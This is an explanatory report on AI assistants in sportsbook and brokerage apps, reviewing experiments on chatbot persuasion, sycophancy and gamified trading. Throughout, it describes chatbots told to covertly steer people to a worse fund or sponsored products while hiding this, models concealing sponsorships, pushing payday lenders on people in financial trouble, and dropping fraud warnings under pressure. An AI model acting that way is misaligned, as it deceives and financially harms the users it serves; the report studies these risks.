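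AceAI has a fixed response for customers in distress. If someone writes "I'm going to lose my house", the system skips the usual answer and shows them where to find help with gambling. The early prototype did not handle such messages, and FanDuel added the safeguard before release. A fixed message prevents the model from generating its own reply, and it is better than what most of the Dutch mystery shoppers received. However, it works only if the system recognises the problem. A customer who asks for a parlay to win back the $400 he lost last night may be in just as much trouble, but his message looks like an ordinary request for a bet.

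Fanatics, a rival sportsbook, also screens each message to its customer-support agent, using a classifier that checks for signs of problem gambling, according to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *How Fanatics Betting and Gaming built a multi-agent customer support system*. This is easier for a support agent than for a betting assistant, because a support agent isn't expected to build the customer's next bet.

FanDuel's wider policy goes further than showing a help message. In its *Response to Senator Blumenthal and Representatives Foushee and Tonko’s Request for Information* (2026), the company wrote that its staff watch for signs of distress in the app's chat, and that it permanently excludes any customer who discloses a gambling problem. The letter does not mention AceAI, so it is unclear whether customers who disclose a problem to the assistant are also excluded. If they are, the rule would protect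 people who have decided to stop, but it might discourage those who still want to bet from telling AceAI about their problem.

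## An experiment in which a chatbot sold the worse fund

Three economists at the University of Bayreuth in Germany ran the kind of comparison that neither Robinhood nor FanDuel has published, though only for a single financial decision. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two funds while a chatbot quietly promoted one of them. For any given investor, one fund always paid less than the other, whatever the market did. Picking that fund, known as a dominated choice, was a mistake regardless of the investor's attitude to risk, so the researchers could count mistakes without knowing what each investor wanted.

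### The savings plan and its two providers

Each investor set up a savings plan with six simulated periods and received 100 units of experimental money, worth 25 pence, in each period. At the start, the investor chose a fixed amount to put into a fund every period. The rest went into a savings account that paid no interest. The fund tracked a fictitious share index, which had a 70% chance of rising by 30% in each period and a 30% chance of falling by 10%.

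Only then did he see the exact fees of the two providers. Provider A took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the fund's final value. Provider B took 6 units from each payment and 3% of the final value. Both funds tracked the same index, so the market multiplied whatever was left after fees by the same factor, and only the fees and the amount invested could make one better than the other. If *b* is a provider's charge on each payment and *m* its percentage fee at the end, A pays more whenever the amount invested per period, *x*, satisfies

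x < [b_B(1 − m_B) − b_A(1 − m_A)] / (m_A − m_B)

With the fees in the experiment, this gives (6 × 0.97 − 2 × 0.91) / 0.06, or about 66.7. So A was better for anyone who invested 66 units or less, and B was better for anyone who invested 67 or more.

| Amount invested per period | Left after A's fees | Left after B's fees | Better fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 38 × 0.91 = 34.58 | 34 × 0.97 = 32.98 | A |
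| 100 | 98 × 0.91 = 89.18 | 94 × 0.97 = 91.18 | B |

The investor who puts in 40 units ends with about 5% more in A than in B, whether the index rises in all six periods or falls in all six. He ends with 573 units in A or 547 in B if it rises, and 146 or 139 if it falls.

### The advisers

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research, in April and May 2026. The final sample included 3,700 people, 2,300 of them investors. Participants earned £2.50 plus whatever their decisions brought in, £4.46 on average, for about 14 minutes.

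One group of investors chose a fund without advice. A second group could send up to ten messages to a chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, that the researchers presented as an AI adviser. A third group used the same chatbot but learned that it came from their bank. Another participant played the bank, made no decisions, and received £2.50 if the investor picked the fund that the chatbot was promoting. In a fourth group, the adviser was another participant with no particular training, who could earn the same £2.50. A smaller, exploratory group had advisers who had listed their job on Prolific as financial adviser.

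A random draw decided which fund each adviser promoted. The chatbot's instructions told it to "subtly steer" undecided investors towards that fund and never to mention that it was committed to one. It had to answer in at most three short sentences and avoid calculations unless the investor asked for one. The model could have given good advice, since it picked the better fund 99% of the time when the researchers asked it neutrally, using 1,000 randomly drawn investment amounts.

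### What the investors chose

The table gives the share of investors who chose the better fund.

| Adviser | Investors | Adviser promoted the better fund | Adviser promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 63.7% (no promotion) | 63.7% (no promotion) |
| Neutral chatbot | 600 | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 600 | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Untrained adviser | 600 | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Finance professional | 200 | 82.2% | 38.4% |

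Compared with no advice, the neutral chatbot raised the share of correct choices by 23.6 percentage points when it was instructed to promote the better fund and cut it by 29.3 points when it was instructed to promote the worse one. If it promoted each fund half the time, about 61% of investors would choose correctly, slightly fewer than with no advice.

The bank's chatbot also moved people more than the untrained advisers did, by 9.9 points towards the better fund and 13.6 points towards the worse one. Its lead over the professionals is less certain. When Greubel and colleagues combined the two chatbot groups, the chatbots were 6.4 points ahead of the professionals in promoting the better fund, but this is weak statistical evidence with a group this small. Their 3.6-point lead in promoting the worse fund could easily be due to chance.

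The researchers ran the groups on different days, and the groups differed somewhat. For example, 38% of the investors without advice came from Africa, compared with 16% of those with an untrained adviser. Adjusting for such differences barely changed the results. The neutral chatbot's effects became 21.6 and 30.2 points. Comparing investors within each chatbot group gives stronger evidence, because the fund the chatbot promoted was chosen at random. The difference within the group was 52.8 points for the neutral chatbot and 54.8 for the bank's.

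Among investors who put in 67 units or more, for whom fund B was better, 87.7% of those without advice chose correctly. When a chatbot promoted the worse fund, only about 48% did. Greubel and colleagues therefore doubt that financial literacy protects people from biased advice. But among investors who put in less, for whom A was better, 72% of those without advice also chose B. Many people in both groups may have picked B for its lower percentage fee, which looks like the headline cost of a real fund. If so, some of the 87.7% were right by luck, and the drop to 48% is weak evidence of how well knowledgeable investors resist a chatbot.

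Investors with smaller amounts had the most to gain from honest advice. Only 28.1% of them chose the better fund on their own, compared with 74.4% when the neutral chatbot promoted it and 85.6% when the bank's chatbot did.

Investors were only slightly less satisfied when the chatbot gave bad advice. On a five-point scale, those with the neutral chatbot rated their satisfaction at 4.08 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. A firm that judged its agent mainly by customer satisfaction, one of FanDuel's measures for AceAI, could miss bad advice.

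### Why the chatbot persuaded more people

Greubel and colleagues compared transcripts from the chatbots with those from the human advisers. Investors most often sent one message to the chatbot or adviser, so longer conversations can't explain the difference. The arguments were also similar. The chatbots referred to fees in 90.8% of chats and the advisers in 80.5%, and both made clear recommendations at similar rates. After accounting for the types of argument, the chatbots were still about 10 points ahead.

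The researchers had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each adviser sounded, from 1 to 9, without telling it who the adviser was. The chatbots averaged 6.2 and the people 4.7. When they accounted for this score, the chatbots' lead shrank from 12.2 points to 2.2, which could be due to chance. But when they also accounted for features such as tone and length, the lead was 6.3 points.

This explanation is fairly weak. It is close to a truism that persuasive-sounding advice persuades people, and we can't tell from the score what made the advice sound persuasive. GPT-5 mini also rated text it had written itself, although another company's model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave similar results. Investors also knew whether their adviser was a person or an AI, and they may have trusted the AI more regardless of what it wrote. To test this, researchers would have to show people the same advice, labelled as a person's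 for some and an AI's for others.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) looked more closely at sales tactics. The researchers asked 2,012 American e-book readers to pick a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either a search page or a chatbot based on one of five leading models. A computer randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored.

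| How people found a book | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% |

The chat format by itself made little difference. The instruction to persuade added 34 points, which suggests that an agent with no sales goal may steer customers much less than these results imply.

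The chatbots praised the sponsored books and played down the others. Conversations in which a chatbot added caveats to the other books, or described them flatly, were the most likely to end with a person choosing a sponsored book. This is only a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics. It would help explain why only 22.3% of people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot noticed any bias, since people can discount gushing praise but can't easily recognize a dull description of another book as part of the sales pitch.

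The sponsored books were not worse than the others, so the harm to readers is unclear. When Salvi and colleagues offered people a dollar in place of the book they had chosen, all five groups kept the book at similar rates. The Bayreuth experiment is better evidence of harm, because its investors lost money when they followed the chatbot and chose the worse fund.

### Whether disclosing the conflict helped

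Investors who used the bank's chatbot read that the participant playing the bank would receive a bonus, "the size of which depends on your choice of fund provider". They did not learn how large the bonus was or which fund would earn it, so even an investor who took the disclosure seriously could not know which recommendation to distrust.

The disclosure had no detectable effect. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, 35.2% of investors with the bank's chatbot chose correctly, compared with 34.4% with the neutral one. The margin of error on that difference is about 8 percentage points, so the disclosure may have helped a little. The researchers also named the bank at the same time as they revealed its interest. Naming the bank may have made some investors trust the chatbot more, which would have hidden any suspicion that revealing the interest caused.

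Salvi and colleagues gave readers a more specific warning. They said in advance that the chatbot would promote some books, and they labelled each promoted title. Sponsored choices fell by 5.7 percentage points, to 55.5%, but the drop could be due to chance. A rough calculation from their standard errors shows that the result is consistent with anything from no benefit to a cut of about 12 points. They also tested the labelled version a few weeks after the unlabelled one, with different people.

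A fuller disclosure worked better in a political experiment. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among people who saw no notice, and by 13.1 among those who saw a prominent label identifying the content as AI-generated. Nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI, so the label gave them no new information. A third group saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal, and their support rose by only 6.3 points.

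Because the third group saw everything at once, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't separate the effect of knowing the chatbot's position from the effect of learning that it was supposed to hide its goal. Learning that it was supposed to hide its goal may well be what makes people suspicious. Labels that describe a chatbot's general character seem to do less. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a study that recruited 2,800 people, found that warnings about flattery changed people's opinions of the chatbot but not its effect on them.

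A matching notice for the Bayreuth investors would have told them that the bank had instructed its chatbot to promote Provider B and conceal this. None of these experiments tested such a notice on a financial choice. Even if the notice worked as well as it did in politics, about half of the chatbot's influence would remain.

### How models respond to a commercial instruction

The Bayreuth chatbot was instructed never to deviate from its assigned fund. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as travel assistants for a company that earned commission from certain airlines. The instructions encouraged the models to recommend sponsored flights but did not require it, and each model could instead recommend a similar flight at little more than half the price.

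Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. When a customer had already chosen another airline, the models often brought up a sponsored flight anyway, and on average they concealed the sponsorship in about 65% of those cases. The researchers found no false statements about prices or flight times, so a check for factual errors would have missed this behaviour.

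The models also recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of customers who seemed better off and 48.6% of those who seemed poorer, though nobody had told them to treat the two groups differently. An agent in a brokerage app often has the customer's exact balance, so it would not need to guess how wealthy the customer is.

Instructions to serve only the customer reduced sponsored recommendations in many models. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsored flight more often under most of these instructions, sometimes over 90% of the time. A firm that instructs its agent to act in the customer's interest would have to test whether the agent follows that instruction.

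Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated these tests in *Just Ask for a Table* and found a simple defence for customers. Ten open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, but only 1.0% of the time if the customer first asked for a neutral comparison table. This works well for flights because a table makes the cheaper price obvious. The Bayreuth investors could already see both sets of fees, and over a third of those without advice still chose wrongly, so they would have needed a table of final payouts.

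The defence also depends on the customer comparing products, which someone in financial trouble may not do. Wu and colleagues had users describe serious money problems to models whose instructions favoured payday lenders, which make short-term, very expensive loans. Every model they tested except Claude 4.5 Opus promoted the lenders in more than 60% of trials. Maier and colleagues found a rate of 95.8% across the ten open models they tested. These tests measured what models recommend, and no real customer took a loan.

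### From choosing a fund to taking more risk

The Bayreuth experiment does not measure whether the chatbot induced investors to take more risk. Investors fixed the amount they put into the index before the chatbot wrote to them, and both funds tracked the same index. Those who moved to the worse fund even took slightly less risk, because its higher fees shrank both their gains and their losses. Greubel and colleagues could have measured the effect on risk by letting the chatbot talk to investors before they chose the amount.

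The stakes were also tiny. An investor who put in 40 units lost about 4.5 pence on average by choosing the worse fund, and nobody could expect to lose more than 9 pence. Few people will do careful arithmetic for that, so some may have followed the chatbot to save effort. They might check more with real savings, although people often overlook fees there too. A fee of half a percentage point a year looks trivial in any single year, but it costs about $7,600 over thirty years on $10,000 growing at 6% a year.

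The researchers also told the chatbot what to promote. Their results show how much influence such an instruction can have, but they don't show that any brokerage or sportsbook has given one. The investors used the chatbot only once, for a few minutes. A customer who uses an agent every day might learn to distrust it, or might stop checking its suggestions.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, came closer to measuring risk. It reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the US and India, three each on health, public policy and finance. In the finance experiments, people divided a hypothetical sum, $1,000 in the US, between a stable fund and a risky one. They then either talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which argued for one of the funds, or read cards that leaned toward the same fund, and divided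 the money again. Afterwards they could keep a small bonus, $1 in the US, or stake some of it on their chosen mix, with a chance of doubling it and a risk of losing half.

People who talked to the model were more likely than those who read the cards to shift their money in the promoted direction, and more likely to stake their bonus. Of the results in these experiments, the second comes closest to showing an agent leading people to put more money at risk. But some people staked their bonus on a mix that was mostly the stable fund, and the main results combine conversations in which the model argued for caution with those in which it argued for risk.

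## Experiments on agreeable and warm AI advice

The Bayreuth chatbot promoted a fund because the researchers had told it to. An agent with nothing to sell could also increase risk-taking by agreeing with what the customer already wants to do. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested this on 30 kinds of decision, but found that talking to a sycophantic chatbot usually moved people away from their first inclination.

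### How the sycophancy experiment worked

The experiment ran in March 2026 with 1,510 American adults. Each made ten of the 30 decisions, such as how to invest $1,000, how much money to share with a stranger, or how much tax somebody owed. Each decision followed these steps.

1. The participant read about the decision and answered two questions to show that they understood it.
2. They said which way they were leaning, for example towards a stock fund or towards a savings account.
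3. The software randomly gave them no chatbot, a standard chatbot or a more sycophantic one. Chats lasted up to four minutes.
4. They made their final decision and said how certain they were. Those who had chatted also rated the chatbot.

Each participant went through all three conditions, on different decisions. Both chatbots ran on GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o, and their instructions differed by one sentence, which told the more sycophantic chatbot to help participants "feel confident in the way they're leaning and the reasons they provide". The software drafted each participant's first message, which told the chatbot which way they were leaning.

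Conlon and Schwardmann had another language model count the arguments in each chat. It agreed with human raters 79% of the time, slightly more often than the raters agreed with each other. About 62% of the standard chatbot's arguments supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic chatbot.

### What the chats did to people's choices

If sycophancy makes people more extreme, a chat should push people with opposite leanings further apart. So the researchers measured the gap between the average choices of those leaning towards a higher answer and those leaning towards a lower one. They expressed this gap in standard deviations so that they could combine answers given in dollars, hours and percentages.

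| Chatbot | Change among people leaning higher | Change among people leaning lower | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −0.11 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| More sycophantic | −0.01 | +0.02 | −0.03 |

Without a chatbot, the gap was 1.03 standard deviations, so the standard chatbot closed about a fifth of it. If the standard deviation for an investment decision were $300, the two groups would end up about $245 apart with the standard chatbot, instead of $310 without one. The more sycophantic chatbot left the gap roughly unchanged, so the added sycophancy cancelled the moderating effect of the chat but did not make people more extreme than they would have been alone.

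Of 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82% had predicted, contrary to this result, that a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap.

Part of the 0.22 may come from how the experiment measured choices. Three of the decisions had only two possible answers. If nearly everyone who leans towards cooperating does cooperate, any confusion from a chat can only lower that group's average, which looks like moderation. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced these three choices with people's stated certainty, the gap closed by about 0.13, which is a much smaller effect but still a clear one.

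The results for confidence are more worrying. After talking to the more sycophantic chatbot, people were more confident in the side they had first leaned towards. The gap in confidence between the two groups grew by 0.12 standard deviations, although their choices hardly changed. A trader who becomes more confident in the same plan might hold a losing position for longer or stake more the next time. The experiment could not detect this because participants made each decision only once.

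### The portfolio task and other risky choices

Seven of the 30 decisions involved risk and five were financial. The portfolio task was in both groups. The table shows how each chatbot changed the gap. For decisions with only two answers, it uses stated certainty.

| Decisions | Standard chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | −0.14 | 0.00 |
| Financial | −0.15 | −0.12 |
| Involving risk | −0.09 | +0.05 |

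None of the four results for financial and risky decisions is statistically significant at the 5% level. For risky decisions, the margin of error is about 0.15 either way, so the more sycophantic chatbot could have widened the gap by as much as 0.2 or narrowed it by 0.1. These results are too imprecise to rule out the effect that matters most for a trading app.

The figures also don't show whether people took more risk, because they average answers from two tasks that measured risk in opposite directions. In one task, participants ran a small cola business, and a higher answer meant producing more and risking unsold stock. In the other, they stated the chance of winning that would make a lottery worth as much as a safe payment, and a higher answer meant more caution. The average can still indicate something about agreement between people.

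In the financial decisions, people who leaned towards a higher answer gave lower ones after either chat, by 0.17 standard deviations with the standard chatbot and 0.19 with the more sycophantic one. A higher answer could mean wanting more money in stocks or expecting a larger rise in the market, but it could also mean saving more, paying extra for a hybrid car or guessing a bigger tax bill. The result is encouraging in that even the more sycophantic chatbot may have tempered some optimism about the market, but it doesn't isolate that effect.

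The portfolio task comes closest to what a brokerage customer does. Participants split $1,000 between a savings account that paid 2% and a real stock fund that had historically returned about 5% a year. If the software picked this decision for payment, they received the value of their portfolio a year later, divided by 350. Someone who had put everything into the fund would have lost about 57 cents if it had fallen 20%.

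Only one task, which asked how much people would pay for coffee, gave Conlon and Schwardmann any evidence that the standard chatbot widened the gap, and that evidence was marginal. Like the other tasks, the portfolio task gave none. But only about 500 people did it, roughly 170 per condition, so a modest effect would have been easy to miss.

Two of the published chats show how a chatbot can flatter someone and still steer them towards a less extreme choice. In the first, a participant leaning towards savings told the standard chatbot that a 15% fall would bother them. It agreed that caution made sense, then suggested putting a fifth in the fund, and the participant invested $200. In the second, a participant leaning towards the fund talked to the more sycophantic chatbot, which praised their willingness to take risk. When they asked about a bad year, it suggested an even split, and they invested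 $650.

### Why flattery did not make people more extreme

Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that people learn from the chatbot and discount its flattery. The standard chatbot made people more accurate on questions with a right answer. People who leaned in opposite directions also converged more in chats where the chatbot stated more checkable facts, and less in chats where it agreed with them or flattered them more. These patterns in the chats are correlations, so they support the explanation but don't prove it.

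The researchers also set out the idea as a small mathematical model. The chatbot has an honest estimate of the best choice but shifts its advice towards the user's leaning by some amount, the slant. The user subtracts the slant they expect, then moves part of the way towards what is left. If *w* is the weight the user gives to the advice, then

change in gap = *w* × [2 × (actual slant − expected slant) − initial gap]

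Suppose one customer wants 20% of her savings in stocks and another wants 60%, and the chatbot's honest estimate is 40% for both. Each customer expects the chatbot to slant its advice by 10 points and gives that advice a weight of one quarter.

| Actual slant | Chatbot's advice | Advice after the customers' discount | Final choices | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 30% and 50% | 40% and 40% | 25% and 55% | 30 points |
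| 30 points | 10% and 70% | 20% and 60% | 20% and 60% | 40 points |
| 40 points | 0% and 80% | 10% and 70% | 17.5% and 62.5% | 45 points |

The gap started at 40 points. Flattery makes customers more extreme only when the part they don't expect exceeds half of their initial disagreement, and the part they do expect does no harm. In the experiment, the result for the more sycophantic chatbot seems to have been close to the middle row.

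Under the model, people who underestimate the flattery also benefit less from a chat. Participants who used AI at least weekly moved closer together by 0.26 standard deviations after talking to the standard chatbot, compared with 0.10 for those who used it less. This is consistent with the model, although frequent users may differ in other ways, such as education. Someone new to both investing and chatbots would be the least able to allow for the flattery.

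### Which advisers people prefer

If customers preferred flattery, firms would have a commercial reason to supply more of it. Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants after each chat whether they wanted the same chatbot again, and acted on the answer for a random 1% of them. People chose the same one about 65% of the time. That share was 1.5 percentage points lower for the more sycophantic version, which could be chance, and people rated it very slightly less useful and less enjoyable. They more clearly preferred the newer GPT-5.2 to GPT-4o, by about 5 points.

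The researchers also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but none was as sycophantic as the more sycophantic of the researchers' own chatbots, and sycophancy showed no upward trend since 2024. They conclude that market pressure is not making models more flattering. This is reasonable for general assistants that compete for satisfied users, but a sportsbook that judges its assistant partly by how many bets customers abandon might keep a flattering version even if customers liked it slightly less.

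A smaller study, *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025), found that people did prefer the worse adviser. In a laboratory, 64 participants were each assigned an investor to play, such as a cautious retiree-like figure who wants steady dividends or a risk-taker looking for undervalued companies. An AI adviser asked about their preferences and then discussed several stocks with them, one at a time. The participants rated the stocks, and the researchers compared their rankings with a financial expert's view of which stocks suited each investor.

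Some participants compared an extroverted adviser persona, which was outgoing, agreeable and open, with a conscientious one, which was careful, reserved and more anxious. They were more satisfied with the extroverted adviser and felt more emotional trust in it, even though it gave worse advice.

However, the two advisers differed on five personality traits at once. The extroverted one was also told to be low in conscientiousness, which alone could explain careless advice. The participants were acting out someone else's preferences and had none of their own savings at stake. Only part of an already small group saw these two advisers. A poor match with the expert's ranking can also mean that a participant chose stocks that were too safe.

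The two studies' findings may be compatible. Conlon and Schwardmann made a chatbot argue more for the user's side, whereas Takayanagi and colleagues changed a chatbot's whole personality. People may enjoy a lively, friendly adviser without wanting one that agrees with them more.

### What warmth does to a model's accuracy

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether a firm can make an agent's tone friendlier without changing the content of its answers. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style with the same meaning, then trained five models on the rewritten replies, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama. They compared each trained model with its original version on questions about general facts, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

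The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the original models, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The difference was 11 points when the user added a mistaken belief, for example by asking for the capital of France and saying it was probably London. When the user wrote that they felt down, the difference averaged 11.9 points, even on questions without a mistaken belief.

Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold, direct style, to check that warmth was responsible rather than the extra training. These models did about as well as the originals or better. All but the smallest of the warm models kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a firm that ran only such tests on its newly warm agent could miss the problem.

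After a bad week, a customer might write that he feels terrible and that his shares are bound to recover. That message would contain both of the cues that made warm models less reliable. Still, none of the test questions was about investing or betting, and nobody acted on the answers. A model also cannot look up whether a share will recover, so a warm model's mistake would more likely be to leave out a warning than to say something false.

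Accuracy fell by a smaller amount, and less consistently, when the researchers instructed three models to be warm instead of training them to be. Robinhood's engineers describe Cortex's identity as part of its standing instructions, so this evidence suggests that a friendly Cortex would carry a smaller risk than a model trained to be friendly. The models in the study date from 2024, and newer ones may lose less accuracy.

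### Sycophancy tests on financial questions

In *The Price of Agreement*, Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Writer tested eight newer models on financial questions with known answers. Most answers were figures that the model had to find in company filings or calculate from them. In some tests, the user rejected the model's answer and proposed a wrong one. In others, the model received a user profile with beliefs, preferences and past behaviour that pointed away from the right answer. The table gives the share of correct answers for three of the models on one set of questions.

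| Model | No pressure | User proposes a wrong answer | Misleading user profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 87% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% | 69% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 71% | 24% |

Harmless extra information barely affected these models, so the profile's misleading content must have caused most of the decline. GPT-5.2 did not give way when a user openly contradicted it, but it lost 38 points when the same kind of pressure came from a profile. Only about a quarter of its answers acknowledged the profile's influence. On a harder set of tasks, where the models had to search for documents themselves, GPT-5.2's score fell from 67% to 52%, while Claude Opus 4.5's did not fall.

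This matters for agents in trading apps because they have a built-in profile of the customer. A record full of bets on one industry could bias Cortex's reading of a company's results even if the customer says nothing. Zhao and colleagues designed their profiles to mislead, however, so real ones would probably do less harm. When a second model first removed the biased material, GPT-5.2 recovered to 67%, still well short of 87%.

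In *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, Cho, Bae and Kim (2026) had three older models fill in the broker Charles Schwab's risk questionnaire as if they were investors. GPT-4o had an average risk score of 25 with no further description, 11 when told it was risk-averse and 39 when told it was risk-seeking. The other two models shifted in much the same way. The models were playing investors, not advising them, but the result suggests that an agent could readily adopt a customer's description of himself. An agent should take some account of what a customer wants, but if he calls himself a risk-taker after three lucky trades, it should also ask whether he can afford to lose.

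### Investors who want to hear yes

Models have performed well when advising investors who are keen on a fraud. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, ran 3,360 conversations in which seven models advised on twelve investments, ranging from index funds, through riskier but legitimate products, to frauds such as schemes promising impossible returns. Half of the simulated investors asked for an honest assessment, and the other half said they were already enthusiastic. For comparison, 1,201 people, most of whom scored well on financial literacy, also acted as advisers.

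Investors' enthusiasm did not weaken the models' warnings about fraud. On a scale from 0 to 5, the warnings averaged 4.57 for neutral investors and 4.64 for enthusiastic ones. No model endorsed a fraud in its first reply, whereas 13% to 14% of the human advisers did. After the investors pushed back, for example by saying that they had done their research or that friends had invested, the models switched to endorsing the investment in only 9 of 3,350 observations.

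Results varied widely between models. GPT-4o mini's warnings weakened by 2.3 points on the five-point scale after one round of pressure, while those of Claude and Gemini became slightly stronger. In one published example, GPT-4o mini dropped its warning entirely and gave the investor a checklist for going ahead. A firm that picks a small model to save money could end up with an agent that weakens its warnings under pressure.

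Fraud is also easier to judge than most of what brokerages and sportsbooks offer. A promise of 40% a year with no risk is a scam for any customer, but an option that expires on Friday or a six-part parlay is legal, and whether it is a bad idea depends on the customer's finances and reasons. The products most like these in the experiment were the riskier legitimate ones, such as a property fund that borrows heavily. The models disagreed much more about those, with an average warning of 3.6 from Claude and 1.9 from Gemini.

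The models could also be too cautious. They endorsed the safest investments, such as a fund tracking the S&P 500, only 44% of the time, compared with 78% for the human advisers. Someone who keeps all their money in cash because an agent was noncommittal about index funds gives up the returns they could expect from investing.

### From these experiments to a trading app

None of these studies varied warmth alone and measured how much money people put at risk. Ibrahim and colleagues isolated warmth best but tested only models. Conlon and Schwardmann measured people's decisions, many with real money, but their extra sentence changed the chatbot's arguments as well as its tone. In their data, the share of supporting arguments was the best predictor of people's choices and flattery the weakest, which suggests a pleasant manner may matter less than what the agent leaves out. The Google DeepMind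 experiments compared Gemini with written cards, not a warm model with a neutral one.

The results differ partly because the studies measure different things. A model's wording can become more sycophantic, as in the work of Ibrahim and Zhao, while the reader still learns enough to make a more moderate choice.

The agent's purpose probably matters more. Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbots had no stake in what people decided, whereas a broker's agent may be set up to favour trading. Their measure would not necessarily reveal such a push. Suppose that in the earlier example, where the expected slant is 10 points, the broker's agent adds another 20 points towards stocks for both customers. They don't expect this, so they end up with 30% and 60% in stocks instead of 25% and 55%. Both hold 5 points more in stocks, but the gap between them is still 30 points.

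In the experiment, people leaned both ways on most tasks, and the chatbot moderated them by raising considerations that each side had neglected. Betting apps differ because almost everyone who asks AceAI for a parlay is already leaning towards a bet. AceAI mostly provides information about players and odds, so it may offer few arguments against betting.

Longer use could weaken or strengthen an agent's influence on customers. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had three or four minutes per chat and finished within about an hour. The effect did not change over the ten decisions, but participants who used AI frequently did better, so familiarity might teach customers to discount flattery. But an agent that remembers a customer for months can learn which encouragement he responds to, and he may come to treat it as a friend. Sportsbooks already pay VIP hosts to maintain personal relationships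 with high-spending customers, presumably because this works better than a single conversation.

An average over ordinary adults is also weak evidence about people who gamble compulsively. If one participant in fifty had a serious gambling problem, only about ten such people did the portfolio task, spread over three conditions, and even a very large effect on them would not have been visible in the average. Compulsive gamblers may also benefit less from the information that helped everyone else. A man trying to win back $400 he lost last night often knows that the odds are against him, so more information about the odds may not slow him down, while a friendly comment about his next bet could still encourage him.

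## Trials of gamified trading apps

A trading app can change how people trade even if it never converses with them. Regulators and economists have tested this with simulated apps in which some people see a feature such as a prize draw and others do not. Concerns about real apps, including those in a complaint that Massachusetts filed against Robinhood in 2020, prompted much of this work. The trials indicate how much influence an app may have before a firm adds an agent to it.

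Most trials of gamified trading apps count trades, which is a poor measure of risk. Suppose one customer has $1,000 in a stock fund and sells and rebuys it ten times in a month, at $1 a trade. His 20 trades cost him $20, and a 10% fall in the fund would cost him about $100. Another customer has $1,000, borrows $4,000 and buys $5,000 of the same fund in a single trade. A 10% fall would cost her $500, half of her own money. A feature could therefore lead more customers to trade often without leading any to borrow to invest.

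### The FCA's simulated app

Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), ran one of the largest of these trials. *Digital engagement practices* (Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for 9,140 people in Britain, about half of whom already used trading apps.

1. Each participant received 10,000 experimental pounds, worth 50 pence, and divided the money among nine investments. Three were low-risk funds that moved roughly like a stock market index. Three companies moved like a large technology share and three like a cryptocurrency.
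2. Prices then changed every five seconds for five minutes. All nine investments grew by 4% a minute on average, so the riskiest ones offered no higher average return.
3. Participants could keep trading, at a fee of 2% per trade, or switch to another screen and type short codes for a penny each.

The best plan was to invest everything at the start, stop trading and type codes. Any later trade cost money and was no more likely to make a profit than leaving the investments alone.

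The software randomly gave participants a plain app or one of four versions with an added feature.

- **Flashing prices.** Prices flickered green or red as they rose or fell, with arrows.
- **Push notifications.** Every 15 seconds a message appeared about a price move, such as "Is it time to buy or sell? Company F had recent gains!" The messages only concerned medium-risk and high-risk companies, and they also appeared while people were typing codes.
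- **Leaderboard.** Participants saw how their returns compared with those of the best traders from an earlier pilot.
- **Points and a prize draw.** Participants received 1,000 points at the start and had a 70% chance of another 1,000 each time they bought something. More points meant a better chance of winning £10. With so many people taking part, each person's chance was worth about a tenth of a penny.

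### More trades, but little change in final portfolios

The first row of the table gives averages for the plain app, and the others show how each feature changed them.

| Version | Trades | High-risk share of trades | High-risk share of final portfolio | Codes typed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain app | 13.6 | 36% | 30% | 15.1 |
| Flashing prices | 0.0 | −0.6 points | −0.4 points | −1.1 |
| Push notifications | +1.5 | +3.5 points | +1.6 points | −3.8 |
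| Leaderboard | +0.6 | +1.8 points | +2.0 points | −2.2 |
| Points and prize draw | +1.6 | +2.0 points | +1.6 points | −3.1 |

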